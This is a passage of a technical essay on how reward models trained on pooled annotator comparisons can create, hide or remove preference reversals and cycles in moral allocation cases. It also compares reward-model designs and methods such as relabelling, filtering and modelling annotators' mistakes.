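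The case for correcting the cycle is stronger than the case for respecting it. There is good evidence of how the mistake arose, the participants' other choices show what they cared about, and the usual moral theories give the same order. Someone who favours respecting people's judgements could accept this correction, because the conclusion of the argument for respecting them makes an exception for independent evidence of a mistake. The case for correction would be much weaker for a cycle like that of Kowalczyk's captain, who has a moral reason for letting the alternatives affect his choice.

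The bystander reversal is different because the choice alone gives no evidence of a mistake. Always correcting the reversal would discard a value that egalitarians hold on reflection, but always keeping it may leave Ana worse off because of a lapse of attention. Asking people why they switched would help. The developer has reason to keep the reversal if they mention the gap between Ben and Carl, and to correct it if they say they forgot about Ana.

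## Reversals created by pooling many people's answers

Reward models learn from the combined answers of many annotators, and the combination can contain a reversal that none of them made. A developer then cannot find out why the reversal occurred by asking annotators why they switched, and would be correcting or respecting a judgement that nobody holds.

Whether pooling can create a reversal depends on the kind of reversal and on whether the developer looks at the annotators' majority choices or the scores of a reward model fitted to them. The table assumes that the same annotators answer every question and that none of them shows the reversal individually.

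| Pattern | Can majority choices show it? | Can fitted scores show it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided switch | No | Yes |
| Bystander reversal | No | Yes |
| Two-sided reversal | Yes | Yes |
| Cycle | Yes | No, because scores always form an order |

### What majorities can and cannot do

In the clinic example, an annotator with separable judgements makes the same choice between plan x (better for Ana) and plan y (better for Ben) whether Carl is well off or badly off. If 60 of 100 such annotators choose x in one version, the same 60 choose it in the other, so the share must stay the same. Similar reasoning applies to one-sided switches. If the share of annotators who would save one life falls from 80% to 40% as cases of paraplegia are added, at least 40% of all the annotators must have changed their answer.

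People also sometimes pick the plan they don't favour, but this doesn't cause a reversal as long as Carl has no effect on how often they do it. Suppose 60 annotators favour plan x, 40 favour plan y, and all of them pick their favourite 90% of the time. Plan x then gets 58% of the choices. If the extra details about Carl distract only the people who favour x, and they now pick it 60% of the time, its share drops to 40%, even though every annotator still picks their favourite more often than not.

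A more ordinary cause of reversals is that different people answer the two versions. Suppose 90% of doctors and 30% of students favour x, whatever Carl's level. If 80 doctors and 20 students answer the first version, 78% favour x. If 20 doctors and 80 students answer the second, 42% do. Giving both versions to the same people prevents this. Assigning people to versions at random also prevents it, apart from chance differences between the groups.

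Pooling can also hide reversals. If 60 of 100 annotators choose x in both versions, perhaps nobody switched, but as many as 80 could have, with 40 moving from x to y and 40 from y to x.

Two-sided reversals are different because a majority can produce one even when every annotator simply adds up the harms. In the earlier example, a doctor can save either one life or a thousand fingers, and either a second life or ten arms. The figures below show how much each of three annotators favours saving the life (positive) or the limbs (negative).

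| | First choice | Second choice | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Annotator 2 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Annotator 3 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Two of the three annotators would save the life in each separate choice, but a majority would let both people die when the choices come as a package. Majority voting does not reflect how strongly annotators 2 and 3 feel about the choice where they are outvoted.

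### Majorities that go round in a circle

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet noticed that individually consistent voters can produce a majority cycle. Kowalczyk's three islands provide an example, in which three equally large groups of annotators add up the harm on each island but disagree about how bad it is to lose an arm or a finger.

| | A: one death | B: 1,000 arms | C: 1,000,000 fingers | Ranking |
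|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 150 | 50 | B, A, C |
| Group 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 | A, C, B |
| Group 3 | 100 | 150 | 200 | C, B, A |

Two-thirds of the annotators would sail to B rather than A, two-thirds to C rather than B, and two-thirds to A rather than C. These majorities form the same cycle as the captain's choices, but none of the annotators believes in limited aggregation. A developer who took this pooled pattern as evidence that the annotators accept Aggregate Relevant Claims would be wrong about all of them.

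Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also proved that when there are at least three annotators and each one's ranking is partly random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

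In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (under 6%) produce a cycle. But ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so on average between six and seven of those sets will be cyclical.

Judgements about whom to help are probably less haphazard than this. The islands range from one person suffering a severe harm to very many people suffering a mild one, and someone who cares mostly about severity, or mostly about numbers, won't put the middle island last. Group 2 does put it last, and the majority could not cycle without annotators like these. So the theorem gives good reason to expect cycles somewhere in a large and varied dataset, but only weak reason to expect one in any particular comparison of this sort.

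Even without a cycle, pooled choices may not fit a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula also constrains the sizes of the majorities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a test that checks options three at a time. For options A, B and C, the test adds the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the share choosing the first option divided by the share choosing the second. The formula fits only if this total is zero for every three options.

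Suppose 73% of annotators rank three options C, B, A and the other 27% rank them A, B, C. Every pair then splits 73 to 27, and the majority's order is consistent. Equal splits imply equal gaps, but the formula requires the gap between C and A to be twice the gap between neighbours. The best fit therefore predicts about 66% for each neighbouring pair and 80% for C over A. This fit keeps the majority's order, but the fits for some other mixtures of annotators don't.

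### How a reward model counts votes

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below them, and the candidate with the most points wins. With five candidates, a voter's favourite gets four points, the next gets three, and so on down to zero. A candidate's total therefore measures how often they beat a rival picked at random.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to a mixture of annotators ranks options by their Borda count. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the model's input. This usually includes the annotator's identity, because developers combine the data anonymously.

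Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its main equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results, published in 1929. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Raising an option's score makes the model predict more wins for it. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising the score would improve the fit.
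2. All the options face the same set of rivals, so an option with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate.
3. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual average win rates, which is the Borda order.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because an option that always wins would otherwise need an infinite score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

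A real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. This can make reversals worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when a score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit sometimes ranks two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

### A bystander reversal that no annotator made

Let xa and ya be the two clinic plans when Carl is badly off, and xb and yb the same plans when he is well off. Let z be an unrelated outcome, such as spending the money on a new waiting room. A hundred annotators rank all five:

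- Sixty rank them xb, yb, xa, ya, z.
- Forty rank them yb, xb, ya, z, xa.

The sixty prefer x to y at either of Carl's levels, and the forty prefer y at either level. Everyone's judgements are separable, and they even fit an additive reward. (For the forty, let y be worth 2 points more than x, let Carl's being well off be worth 3, and put z 1 point above xa.)

| | xb | yb | xa | ya | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
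| Points from each of the sixty | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each of the forty | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Borda count ranks x above y when Carl is well off (xb over yb), but y above x when he is badly off (ya over xa). A Bradley–Terry model with a very light penalty on large scores correctly gives xb a 60% chance of beating yb. But it also gives ya a 58% chance of beating xa, although 60% of the annotators chose xa.

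The unrelated outcome z causes this reversal. The forty place z between ya and xa, so xa loses a comparison that xb doesn't. Without z, x would have a higher mean score than y both when Carl is well off (2.6 to 2.4) and when he is badly off (0.6 to 0.4). Restricting annotators to comparing options for the same case, as developers usually do, doesn't prevent the reversal. If z is one of three candidates in each case, xb still beats yb by 1.6 to 1.4, and ya still beats xa by 1.4 to 1.2.

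Near-copies of z strengthen the effect. With two almost identical waiting rooms on the list, ya's lead over xa rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of copies may have little to do with what anyone values. Their remedy gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. This would undo the effect of the second waiting room, but not of the first.

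Annotators could also cause the reversal on purpose. Suppose the forty really think z is the worst outcome. Their honest ranking would give xa a mean of 1.6, ahead of ya's 1.4. If they pretend to prefer z to xa, their favoured plan, ya, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about.

The same arithmetic produces a one-sided switch. Suppose sixty annotators would always save one life rather than prevent any number of paraplegias, and forty would always prevent the paraplegias, even if there were only ten. All hundred think preventing a thousand paraplegias is better than preventing ten. The Borda means are 1.4 for preventing a thousand, 1.2 for saving the life and 0.4 for preventing ten. The fitted model therefore ranks saving the life above preventing ten paraplegias but below preventing a thousand. None of the annotators would switch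 in this way, although the result looks like a sensible compromise.

Many developers replace the annotators' individual votes with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the clinic example, this gives the ranking xb, yb, xa, ya, z, which removes the false reversal. But replacing the votes also discards the size of each majority, and when majorities form a cycle, the Copeland rule can produce new false reversals.

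Averaging the annotators' own scores would be safer for this purpose, because an average of additive rewards is also additive and so cannot contain a bystander reversal. If x is worth 1 point more than y to each of the sixty, and y is worth 2 points more than x to each of the forty, then y's average is 0.2 points higher, whatever Carl's level. However, comparisons don't include the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the order of the averages from a mixed group's comparisons, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

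A chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions illustrates what gets lost in pooling. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The grant matters a great deal to the minority, and reading about it bothers the majority only slightly. Mentioning it therefore has the higher average value, but the Borda count ranks leaving it out higher.

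### More detailed descriptions of the options

A better reward model may not solve these problems, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model computes each score from a list of numbers called a representation, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score.

Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, which is its average penalty beyond that of a model that knew the true choice rates, into two parts:

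- **Embedding loss** comes from differences between responses that the representation leaves out.
- **Agreement cost** comes from pooled preferences that no set of scores can match, even among the responses that the representation does distinguish.

In their example, two-thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Two yes-or-no features distinguish the responses, but responses 1 and 3 have the same value for the first. A representation with only that feature must predict an even split between 1 and 3, and all the loss is embedding loss. Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses and reduces the embedding loss to zero. However, the model still cannot fit the cycle, so the same amount of loss becomes agreement cost.

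The researchers tested this on artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An unrestricted reward doesn't have to use the extra detail, so if it is perfectly fitted, it should never do worse overall with a more detailed representation. The rise in the total at high levels of detail therefore presumably reflects limits on how the scores were fitted.

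The trade-off applies to bystanders. In the clinic example, omitting Carl's welfare from the representation would remove the false reversal, but it would also remove the majority's preference. The representation would merge xa with xb and ya with yb. Each plan's two Borda means add up to 4.8, so the model would score the plans as equal, although 60% of annotators favour x in each version.

### What comparisons between two options leave out

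Separate information about each type of annotator would help the developer, but anonymous comparisons often can't supply it. Suppose three plans give Ana strong, moderate or weak priority over Ben. Half the annotators strongly want more priority for Ana, and the other half want less just as strongly. Choices between any two plans would then split 50 to 50, as they would if none of the annotators cared which plan was chosen.

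Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this kind of cancellation to prove that one two-way choice per person cannot identify the types, however many people answer. One choice per person among three options can identify them. Suppose three plans differ in priority, and each step up in priority raises a plan's score by 3 for half the annotators and lowers it by 3 for the other half. About 48% of annotators then pick each extreme plan and 5% pick the moderate one, whereas each plan would get a third if nobody cared about priority.

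The positive result holds only if scores are a weighted sum of known features, the options vary enough, and the options a person sees don't depend on their type. The practical gain was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with each user making a single choice. For the two opposed types, the trained models picked the preferred response 58% of the time after learning from three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the types already known reached 71% to 77%.

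*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about correlations, meaning whether people who value one option highly also tend to value another highly. Choices between two options cannot reveal these correlations, but choices of the best of three can, provided that people's values follow a bell-shaped distribution. A developer needs to know this kind of correlation in Carl's case. If people split evenly between x and y in both versions, the half who favour x when Carl is well off may also favour x when he is badly off, or they may all switch to y.

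Collecting more answers from each person also works. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mixture of types. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) sets out a model of this kind, which assumes that people always choose the option they value more and that the developer can find a pair of options that differ in almost any chosen way. The first assumption is doubtful, because people in the experiments on distribution often answered the same question inconsistently. The second is fairly realistic for invented allocation cases, where the developer can set every number.

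### Asking the same person both versions

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't reveal whether an evenly split group is firmly divided, everyone in it is answering at random, or everyone finds the options equal or can't compare them. Asking the same annotators again separates firm disagreement from randomness. If 60% firmly favour x and 40% firmly favour y, two different people disagree 48% of the time, and nobody changes their answer when asked again. If instead everyone has a 60% chance of choosing x each time, two people still disagree 48% of the time, but each person also changes their answer 48% of the time. Letting people decline to choose shows when they find the options equal or can't compare them.

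Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated answers, where repeated questions and the option to abstain were both necessary to tell the three groups apart reliably. For bystander reversals, a developer could combine these two features with both versions of the case:

1. Give each annotator a code, so that their answers stay linked.
2. Ask each person to choose between x and y several times with Carl badly off and several times with Carl well off, in random order and mixed with other questions.
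3. Let people answer that the plans are equally good.
4. Compare how often each person's answers differ between versions with how often they differ within a version.

Suppose, leaving ties aside, that someone chooses x with probability p when Carl is badly off and q when he is well off. Two of their answers to different versions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same version differ with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two versions. The first probability exceeds the second by (p − q)².

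If a separable person slips 10% of the time, p and q are both 0.9. Their answers differ 18% of the time both within and between versions, so the result is zero. If someone usually switches, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, their answers differ 18% of the time within versions and 82% between them, a difference of 64 percentage points. Because p − q is squared, people who switch in opposite directions don't cancel out, so the average over all annotators is zero only if Carl makes no difference to anyone's choices. The waiting room can't affect the result either, because the calculation uses people's direct choices between x and y.

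The main weakness is that the calculation treats repeated answers as independent, but someone who recognises a question may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Their slips would then look like firm opinions. If they recognised the case only when Carl's level was also the same, an ordinary slip would look like a response to Carl. Changing the names and spacing out the questions would help. The extra questions also cost money, though Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers for only a small part of the dataset.

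The same approach works for the other patterns. Having each annotator answer all three island questions several times shows whether that person's own answers cycle, and having them judge both of the doctor's choices and the package shows whether they make the two-sided reversal themselves. Only the people who reverse individually need to explain their reasons.

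## Reward models that remove reversals and reward models that keep them

A developer who wants to keep a reversal needs a reward model that can reproduce it, and some kinds of model cannot, whatever answers annotators give. The kinds below differ in what a score can depend on: each person's welfare considered separately, the whole outcome, a pair of outcomes, or all the available options.

### A sum over people

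The most restrictive kind adds up one term per person:

R(outcome) = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

Here u₁ is the first person's welfare, and g is the function learned in training. As explained earlier, this model can reproduce a one-sided switch but none of the other three kinds of reversal. But it needs relatively few comparisons, because every answer about one group provides information about g, and so about every other group.

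Training still produces a reward when annotators make a reversal that the model cannot reproduce. Take the two clinic plans from the section on separability. Plan x leaves Ana and Ben at 6 each, and plan y leaves Ana at 2 and Ben at 13. Suppose every annotator chooses y when Carl, the bystander, is at 20 and x when he is at 0. In an additive reward, Carl's term cancels:

R(y) − R(x) = g(2) + g(13) − 2g(6)

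The model therefore has one gap for both versions. If half the comparisons come from each version, the best gap is 0 and the model gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred, although no annotator was unsure. If 80% of the comparisons have Carl at 20, the best gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39, and the model gives y an 80% chance in both versions. The last three columns give the penalty per comparison.

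| Comparisons with Carl at 20 | Predicted share choosing y, in either version | Carl at 20 | Carl at 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.500 |

An additive reward removes the reversal, but it favours the plan annotators chose in whichever version was more common in the sample. If the developer had drawn most cases from a clinic with badly off patients, the same annotators would have produced a reward that favours x. Separability doesn't determine which plan should win, so the result here depends on how the developer sampled cases and not on anyone's reflective view.

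The problem is also easy to miss because, in the 80% case, the model's output matches the annotators' choices in 80% of comparisons, which looks like ordinary disagreement among people. A developer would have to check each version separately to see that the model is wrong in every comparison where Carl is at 0 and in none where he is at 20.

### Learned welfare functions

The power means that Pardeshi and colleagues studied have the same limitation. With weights w that add up to 1, the power mean of a list of welfare levels is:

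M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is positive, the outcome with the higher sum inside the brackets has the higher mean. When p is negative, the outcome with the lower sum does, and when p is 0, a weighted sum of logarithms replaces the sum in the brackets. So for any finite exponent, the ranking depends on a sum with one term per person, and changing Carl's level cannot reverse it. Pardeshi and colleagues predict choices from the difference between the logarithms of two means, so Carl's level can affect how confident a prediction is, but not which plan is predicted. With equal weights, x and y tie at an exponent of about 0.38. Training on equal numbers of both versions would either push the exponent to that value or produce a model in which the annotators answer at random.

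The family's advantage is that it needs little data. With known weights, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good fit grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so fitting the model for a thousand people takes about three times as many comparisons as for ten, or about 300 times as many if the weights are unknown. Random labelling errors multiply the number required by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the share of wrong labels. That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are. More data doesn't help with annotators who make a bystander reversal, because they contradict the model in the same kind of case every time.

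Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American food-donation charity. The welfare levels came from models of 18 real stakeholders, but the researchers generated the overall judgements themselves using an exponent they chose. The method recovered this exponent more accurately with more data and less noise. The test shows that the method can recover an exponent from judgements generated with one, but it doesn't show that any real decision-maker's judgements follow one.

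They justify the family with a set of axioms that only power means satisfy, which they credit partly to Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. The resulting rankings are separable, so anyone who accepts the axioms rules out bystander reversals. The family remains a common choice, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses it to cover utilitarian, egalitarian and other kinds of welfare with a single parameter. A developer who adopts it for convenience also accepts separability, which is disputed.

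### One score for the whole outcome

A less restrictive model scores the outcome as a whole. The rank-weighted formula used earlier is one example. A developer who doesn't want to choose a formula can train a network on sets of people. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) names two general designs for sets, Deep Sets and Set Transformer. Deep Sets has this form:

R(outcome) = F(h(u₁) + h(u₂) + … + h(uₙ))

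The function h turns each person's welfare into a list of numbers, and F can combine the totals across people in any way. For example, if h returns 1, u and u², the totals give the number of people, their average welfare and its variance (the average squared distance from the average). Suppose F returns the average minus 0.05 times the variance. With Carl at 20, y scores 8.92 and x scores 8.49. With Carl at 0, y scores 3.37 and x scores 3.60, so the reward switches from y to x, as the annotators did.

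To learn a reversal, the reward model must be trained on comparisons that repeat the same choice with bystanders at different levels. If Carl is at 20 in every training case, additive and whole-outcome rewards fit the data equally well, and the network's design determines how the model scores the choice when he is at 0.

The extra freedom can introduce flaws. Under the formula just given, a gain to anyone more than 10 points above the average lowers the score, even if nobody else loses. A trained network could have a similar flaw that no annotator would endorse, in cases the developer's comparisons don't cover.

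A whole-outcome score can also represent a single two-sided reversal, such as that of the doctor who would save each of two lives separately but not both as a package. The doctor's three comparisons involve six different outcomes, so scores can match all three without contradiction. But the model must also score the mixed package that saves the first life and the ten arms. Any score it gives produces a bystander reversal in one of that package's two comparisons, whether or not the doctor would make one. If the doctor would reject both reversals, the choices form a cycle, and no scalar reward fits them.

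Even a score for the whole outcome covers only one decision at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe two goods that go to two people in separate decisions. Someone who wants each person to get one good can't say who should get the first without knowing who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that a researcher can't learn anything about this priority from comparisons within single decisions, even if the researcher knows to look for it. A clinic that cares about equality among all the patients it treats in a year would have to ask people about that directly, or have them compare whole policies.

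### Comparing pairs without a score

A pairwise preference function takes two outcomes and returns the probability that people prefer the first, with no score behind it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) builds on a function of this kind. If we leave ties aside, the only constraint is that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1:

P(y over y′) + P(y′ over y) = 1

Such a function can represent all four kinds of reversal. In Kowalczyk's puzzle, island A faces one death, island B a thousand lost arms and island C a million lost fingers. The function could record that 80% of annotators choose B over A, 60% choose C over B and 70% choose A over C.

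A reward model that takes two outcomes as input needs more data than one that scores each outcome separately. Fifty outcomes have 49 independent score gaps but 1,225 pairs. If nobody compares A with C, a score model predicts the answer from the comparisons of A with B and B with C, but this fails when people's choices form a cycle. The two-outcome model can generalise from similar pairs, but the developer still needs direct comparisons of every kind of pair that matters.

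Comparisons can also be less reliable than ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested language models that stand in for human annotators. They rewrote the answer a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. This flipped about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared answers side by side, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The test involved four models and no allocation cases, so it gives a reason to check a labelling method but doesn't estimate how often people err.

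In a cycle, every option loses to another, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy here is a way of producing answers, possibly at random. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this approach approximates a much older voting rule called maximal lotteries. Let m(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery π is a set of probabilities for which the following holds, whatever the alternative b:

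Σ π(a) · m(a, b) ≥ 0

If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. The lottery therefore picks x in both versions of the earlier clinic case where the unrelated waiting room made a fitted reward reverse.

For the three islands, the margins per hundred annotators are 60 for B over A, 20 for C over B and 40 for A over C. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the ship sails to A with probability 1/6, to B with 1/3 and to C with 1/2. As a check, this lottery ties with always sailing to A, because B comes up a third of the time and beats A by 60, while C comes up half the time and loses to A by 40.

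When only two islands are in reach, the lottery follows the majority's answer, so it reproduces the cycle. But it doesn't follow the principle that might explain the cycle. When all three islands are in reach, someone who accepts Aggregate Relevant Claims and thinks that the lost arms outweigh the death would always sail to B, whereas the lottery selects B a third of the time.

### Scores that depend on the options

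Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, the health manager's choices between one death, ten severe harms and 200 mild harms form a cycle, but the manager prevents the severe harms when all three options are open. A model can reproduce all of this if an option's score may depend on what else is on offer:

P(choosing a from the set C) = exp(u(a, C)) / Σ exp(u(b, C)), summed over every option b in C

Economists have used this general form since the 1970s. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, simplified it by scoring each option as the sum of separate effects from the other options. Suppose the severe option gets 3 points if the death option is on offer, the death option gets 2 points if the mild option is, the mild option gets 1 point if the severe option is, and every other effect is 0.

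| Options on offer | Death | Severe | Mild | Likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, severe | 0 | 3 | | Severe (95%) |
| Severe, mild | | 0 | 1 | Mild (73%) |
| Death, mild | 2 | | 0 | Death (88%) |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 1 | Severe (67%) |

Ordinary comparison data can't determine these effects. If death and mild each get 4 more points from the other's presence, the choice between the two stays the same. But when all three are on offer, the scores become 6 for death, 3 for severe and 5 for mild, so the manager prevents the death. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of a single size never identify the model, but choices from all sets of two different sizes do if at least one size is neither two options nor the full list. In this example, the three pairs and the full set of three are also enough.

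Seshadri and colleagues' simplification keeps the number of parameters manageable. For ten options, an ordinary score model has 9 free parameters, theirs has 89 and the fully general form has 4,097. Their model needs a fixed list of options, but almost every allocation case is new. Later networks work from descriptions of the options instead. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer set how many other options may jointly affect an option's score, so a model can include the effects of individual rivals without including every possible combination.

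Developers should be careful about treating such effects as evidence of a principle. Shoppers often like a product more when a clearly worse version stands beside it, and this model would learn that habit as readily as respect for a dying person. Pooling answers can also create the appearance of an effect that no annotator shows. Suppose half the annotators always favour Ben's plan, and the other half always favour Ana's, with no preference between two nearly identical versions of it. Each version ties with Ben's plan when compared with it on its own, but when all three are on offer, Ben's plan gets 50% and the two versions get 25% each. The fitted model would wrongly represent each version as making the other less attractive.

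Bystanders also differ from other options, so letting the options affect each other's scores won't make the model sensitive to Carl if the description of each option leaves him out.

| Reward model | One-sided switch | Bystander reversal | Two-sided reversal | Cycle | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over people | Yes | No | No | No | Comparisons that cover the range of welfare levels |
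| One score per outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the choices also form a cycle | No | The same choice with different bystanders, and packages as well as their parts |
| Pairwise preference function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct comparisons of every kind of pair |
| Scores that depend on the options | Yes | Yes, if descriptions include bystanders | Yes | Yes | Choices from sets of at least two sizes |

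### Finding what a simple model misses

A developer can start with an additive reward and look for the places where it fails. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their method has four steps:

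1. Fit a simple model that people can interpret.
2. Train an unrestricted neural network on the same decisions.
3. Find the cases where the two disagree most, and add a principle to the simple model that accounts for them.
4. Repeat until the two predict about equally well.

The researchers compared the simple model with the network because the biggest gaps between a model and raw data are often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, so the researchers did not adjust the simple model to fit the 99.4% result.

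| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A sum of values, one for each pedestrian | 71.9% |
| The same sum, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 75.6% |
| The same model after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Upper bound, from knowing the majority's choice in every dilemma | 80.4% |

The network beat the second model by only 1.2 percentage points, but the second model missed some systematic patterns. In some dilemmas, participants chose between a child and an old person, and in others an adult joined each side. The two adults cancel out in an additive model, but participants penalised the child's side more for crossing illegally when an adult was with the child. Agrawal and colleagues tested 12 such comparisons in a new experiment and predicted a change in the four where the child's side was crossing illegally. They found a significant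 change in three of those four and in one of the other eight.

The share of people who spared the child's side shifted, but the researchers do not report that the majority changed sides. They suggest that participants excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult, which sounds more like a value than a mistake. The method finds patterns that the simple model misses, but it can't show whether a pattern is a value or a mistake, so someone still has to decide whether each one belongs in the reward.

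### Relabelling and filtering

A developer who decides that a reversal is a mistake can try to remove it by showing annotators the conflict and training on their revised answers. Suppose 100 annotators all choose y when Carl is at 20 and x when he is at 0. After seeing the two answers together, 50 keep them, 40 choose x in both versions and 10 choose y in both. Support for y is now 60% with Carl at 20 and 10% with Carl at 0, so a whole-outcome reward still reverses, as half the annotators intended.

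An additive reward trained on equal numbers of both versions would predict y 35% of the time. The answers of the 50 people who still switch cancel out, so the 40 and the 10 who gave up switching determine which option the reward favours. The revised answers are a much better basis for an additive reward than the original ones, but this depends on balanced data. If 80% of the comparisons had Carl at 20, the same answers would produce a tie.

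Revised answers may also depend on how the developer presents the conflict. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests annotators for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice attributed to them is not the one they made. It argues that developers' methods of collecting preferences may shape those preferences in ways that current safeguards do not address. A developer who relabels should at least check that annotators recognise their first answers.

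Filtering takes less work because it only removes comparisons. In the similarity experiment by Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace, people relied on a shortcut mostly when they compared neighbouring options, such as A and B. A developer could drop the four neighbouring pairs among A, B, C, D and E and train on the other six, which still connect all five options. But with only A, B and C, dropping the neighbouring pairs would leave no comparisons for ranking B.

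This kind of filter relies on evidence about how the mistake arises. Removing the comparisons the model fits worst is much riskier. In the earlier example with 80% of comparisons at Carl's higher level, the additive reward's penalty is 1.61 for each comparison with Carl at 0 and 0.22 for each of the rest. A developer who dropped the worst-fitting fifth as noise would delete every case in which Carl is badly off, and the model would then appear to fit perfectly.

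### Modelling the mistake

The developer can instead keep all the answers and include the mistake in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for temptation and false beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They assumed that a person may discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby treats especially attractive, and estimated k together with the person's preferences. In one test, someone ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the doughnut shop was on the way and temptation could explain the visits there. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

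The same approach could handle the similarity heuristic. Suppose a share s of choices between A and B come from the shortcut, which always picks A, and the rest follow the scores:

P(A over B) = s + (1 − s) / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

In the experiment, 58% chose A over B and 54% chose B over C. If the shortcut produced 40% of the choices in both pairs (s = 0.4), only 30% of the remaining choices favour A over B, and 23% favour B over C. The corrected order is then C, B, A, which all four standard views of distribution support. A stays ahead of B if s is below 0.16, so the developer needs to know whether s is above or below that value.

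The choices can't determine this number, because each value of s up to 0.58 has a matching score gap that predicts 58% for A over B. The result mentioned earlier shows that the problem is general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Observers see only the behaviour, and for any reward there is a planner that would produce exactly that behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward.

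Consider someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The person values nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and values making each of these choices in its own context.
- The person values the opposite of every choice and always fails to get it.

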